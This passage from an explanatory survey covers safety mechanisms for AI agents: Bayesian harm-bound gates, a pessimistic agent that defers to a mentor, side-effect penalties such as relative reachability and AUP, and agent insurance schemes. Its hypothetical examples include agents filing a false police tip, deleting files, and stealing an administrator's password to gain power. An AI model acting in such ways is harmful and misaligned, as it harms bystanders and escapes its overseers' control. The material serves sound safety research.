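The more cautious gate ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. With *α* at 1.2%, the gate keeps theory C, which has 9 of the top 99 percentage points, and drops theory D, which has 1 of 100. The gate then uses the highest chance of harm among the remaining theories, which is 20%, and blocks the email.

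Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm never exceeds this figure for any action at any time, provided that:

> *α* < *δ* × (the initial probability of the true theory)

The proof works because evidence rarely makes the true theory much less probable. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below *δ* times its initial value is at most *δ*. With four equally likely theories and *δ* at 5%, *α* has to be below 1.25% for 95% confidence, and the gate in the example meets this condition. With a million equally likely theories, *α* would have to be below one in 20 million. A single alarming theory could then block an action even if the evidence had made that theory very improbable.

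When the data are independent observations from one fixed source, the gate can use a simpler rule. It picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's predicted harm as the bound. This bound also becomes valid eventually, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes. An agent whose actions change what it observes next doesn't get data of this kind.

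The most important condition is that the list must include the true theory. If all four theories assume that suppliers don't talk to one another, when in fact they do, then every theory may predict little harm and the gate will allow the email. More data can only change the relative weights of the four wrong theories. The calculation for the email to the mailing list went wrong in the same way, because the model left out an effect. A longer list of theories makes such an omission less likely, but it also makes the gate refuse more actions.

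The researchers tested their gates on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward is too high. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the agent had to infer which of 1,024 possible reward rules applied. The gate blocked almost everything when *α* was low, and explosions were frequent when it was high. At values in between, the gate did about as well as one that averaged over the possible rules, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The added complexity therefore brought no clear practical gain, even though the true rule was certain to be among those the agent considered.

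The bound also applies to one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

Later work builds on the same idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which predicts and explains instead of pursuing goals, and which averages its estimates of harm over all plausible theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Its theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that, despite the guardrail, raises the odds of that harm beyond a set threshold. People still have to specify the harmful event, but they can do so in ordinary language.

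### An agent that assumes the worst plausible model

Those gates check actions that a separate agent proposes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds caution into the agent itself.

Their agent keeps a list of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability exceeds a threshold *β*, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across the selected models and chooses the plan with the highest such minimum. If plan 1 would earn 0.9 in most of these models but nothing in one, and plan 2 would earn 0.6 in all of them, the agent chooses plan 2.

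An agent this cautious would never try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a human expert, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate for itself by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst case of zero.

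The main theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened before. Imagine a "doom model" that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens, after which the reward is zero forever. If *w* is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start, then:

> P(the agent never causes *E* for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*

As long as *E* hasn't happened, the doom model fits the evidence exactly as well as the truth does, so with *β* close enough to 1, it stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause *E* then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor.

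This method only needs an upper limit on the computation required to recognise the disaster, whereas every other method described so far requires someone to define it. But the theorem assumes that the real world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

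The guarantee has severe practical limits. If the doom model starts with a probability of one in a million, 99% assurance requires a *β* of at least 0.99999999, so the agent has to consider extremely improbable models. Nobody can compute the agent's decisions for a rich set of models, and the results on performance and deferral hold only in the long run, with no estimate of how long that is. The protection covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor has ever sent the police a false tip, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't send one. The protection is also limited to actions that cause *E* immediately. "An action that will eventually lead to *E*" counts as an event too, but recognising it may take more computation than the theorem allows for.

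The paper's first author, michaelcohen (2020), wrote in a forum post with the same title that it was unclear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough to be safe.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, in which case the rate of questions can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to environments where actions can have permanent effects, for agents that can transfer what they learn between similar situations. For an agent that deals with the public, it is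 difficult to decide which situations are similar, because two emails that differ by one word can have very different consequences.

### Penalising side effects

In a comment on michaelcohen's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said the case for pessimism resembles the case for "impact measures", which penalize changing the world too much. Shah doubted that any method that ignores what people value could both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

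One such measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a situation *y* is from a situation *x* as:

> *R*(*x*; *y*) = max over plans of E[*γ*ᴺ]

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. Suppose an agent is clearing disk space, *γ* is 0.9, and *y* is the situation in which a certain file is on the disk. If the agent does nothing, the file stays there and the reachability is 1. If the agent archives the file and could restore it in two steps, the reachability is 0.9² = 0.81, a loss of 0.19. If it deletes the only copy, the loss is 1. The full penalty averages such losses over all situations. With this penalty, Weld and Etzioni's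 softbot would tend to archive files even without a rule about tape.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of situations. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent *could* achieve them:

> penalty = average over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the best score the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a*. With three extra goals, a deletion that lowers one score from 10 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged has a penalty of about 3.3. Stealing an administrator's password might raise all three scores by 5, for a penalty of 5. The formula counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power. The rationale in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is that an action with large effects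 on many extra goals probably has a large effect on what people really want.

Neither penalty guarantees anything by itself, since a large enough reward can outweigh it. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single randomly generated extra goal, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many but not all side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. It also replaces the *Q* values with any scoring function the designer chooses, so the guarantee applies to violations as measured by that function.

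*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a simpler penalty on language-model agents that do favours for other teams. Some favours were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising harm to that team reduced harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier actions had caused instead helped the agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. The penalty applied to a harm that the researchers had already identified, so the test is weak evidence about measures like AUP, which have to work without that information.

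The false police tip shows the difficulty with unidentified harms. After sending it, the agent could do almost everything it could do before, so its scores on most extra goals would hardly change and AUP would give a penalty near zero. Relative reachability would count the tip as a permanent change, because the agent can't unsend the form. But a truthful tip is just as permanent and would get much the same penalty. To treat the two differently, the designer would need a goal or a situation that depends on whether the police have been misled, and a model that predicts whether they will be.

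### Paying for the damage

The remaining option is to accept that some actions will go wrong and arrange compensation in advance. Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for who holds the money during a transaction with an agent and who pays if the agent fails.

In the running example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. The fee goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until an evaluator has checked the result. Escrow is enough for jobs such as writing a report, where the customer risks only the fee.

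Andy also has to hand over the $10 before anyone can check the result. An underwriter offers to cover that money for a premium of $0.20 and requires the agent's provider to lock up $1 as collateral. If Andy pays the premium and the provider posts the collateral, the system releases the $10. If the bank's receipt shows a correct exchange, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and can claim the $10, up to the policy's limit. The provider's collateral can go towards that payment. A user who declines the cover, or whose provider refuses to post collateral, can go ahead only if they explicitly accept the whole risk.

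With full cover, the most Andy can lose financially is the $0.20 premium. This worst-case bound is much like that of an option spread, and it too depends on someone else being able to pay. It also requires an evaluator who can tell whether the job failed.

The underwriter in the researchers' simulation sets the premium by multiplying the estimated chance of failure by the amount the collateral doesn't cover, then adding a margin. For a $1,000 job with a 10% chance of failure and $400 of collateral, the premium before the margin is 10% of $600, or $60. A 20% margin raises it to $72.

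The simulation covered 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no margin, 44.6% of users chose cover and users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt, since a premium without a margin breaks even only on average. With a 100% margin, only 12.6% chose cover and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter stayed solvent at every margin of 10% or more. Failures also fell by 12% to 23%, because some providers refused to post collateral and their jobs didn't go ahead.

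The loss figures leave out the premiums, so they overstate what users gained. In the $1,000 example, cover reduces the user's average loss by $100, and the premium is at least $60. The net saving of up to $40 comes out of the provider's collateral.

The underwriter's ability to recognise risk mattered more than the margin. In a version of the simulation where it missed all the risk, cover was so cheap that 82% of users chose it, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. The simulated users and providers follow invented rules, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but the result does show that cover can be popular even when the underwriter can't pay.

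### What insurers can cover

Real insurers would have to estimate those risks from evidence. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that nobody can insure a general-purpose agent as such, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank. They propose to insure single episodes instead, each consisting of a customer, a task and a record of the agent's actions, in a role with limited permissions. Their premium combines the average loss with the tail:

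> premium = (1 + *θ*) × average loss + *λ* × CVaR₉₅

For the earlier action with an average loss of $245 and a CVaR of $4,800, a *θ* of 20% and a *λ* of 5% give a premium of $534. The premium moves the loss to the insurer but doesn't reduce it. The insurer can reduce it by having risky steps reviewed, run in a sandbox or stopped whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost. On records of 1,000 coding tasks, such controls cut CVaR₉₅ by 72%. Xu and colleagues calculated the losses from written rules because there is no history of real claims. Experts who checked 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295 unchanged.

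Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many customers without a loss can then cover the few who have one. But agents that share a model can fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update costs every customer $10,000. An insurer with 10,000 customers might collect $100 from each, or $1 million a year, and then owe $100 million at once. Adding customers would only increase the amount owed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments.

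Trout and colleagues also report that most of today's insurance coverage for agents is "silent", meaning it comes from older policies written without pricing the risk, and that insurers have begun to exclude that risk. They think coverage worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. For the largest disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over AI, they propose other arrangements, including a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

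Some harms don't fit a payment scheme. Hua and colleagues name defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm as having no agreed monetary value. A court can still award damages for them, but the payment doesn't repair the harm. Money can't make a diagnosis secret again once the patient's family knows it, or bring back someone who has died.

The person harmed may also have no right to file a claim. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, only the user who ordered the job can file one. If the false tip had led the Philadelphia police to arrest an innocent resident of the street it named, that resident would have had no contract with anybody involved. A liability policy or a lawsuit might eventually have paid for lost wages but could not have undone the arrest.
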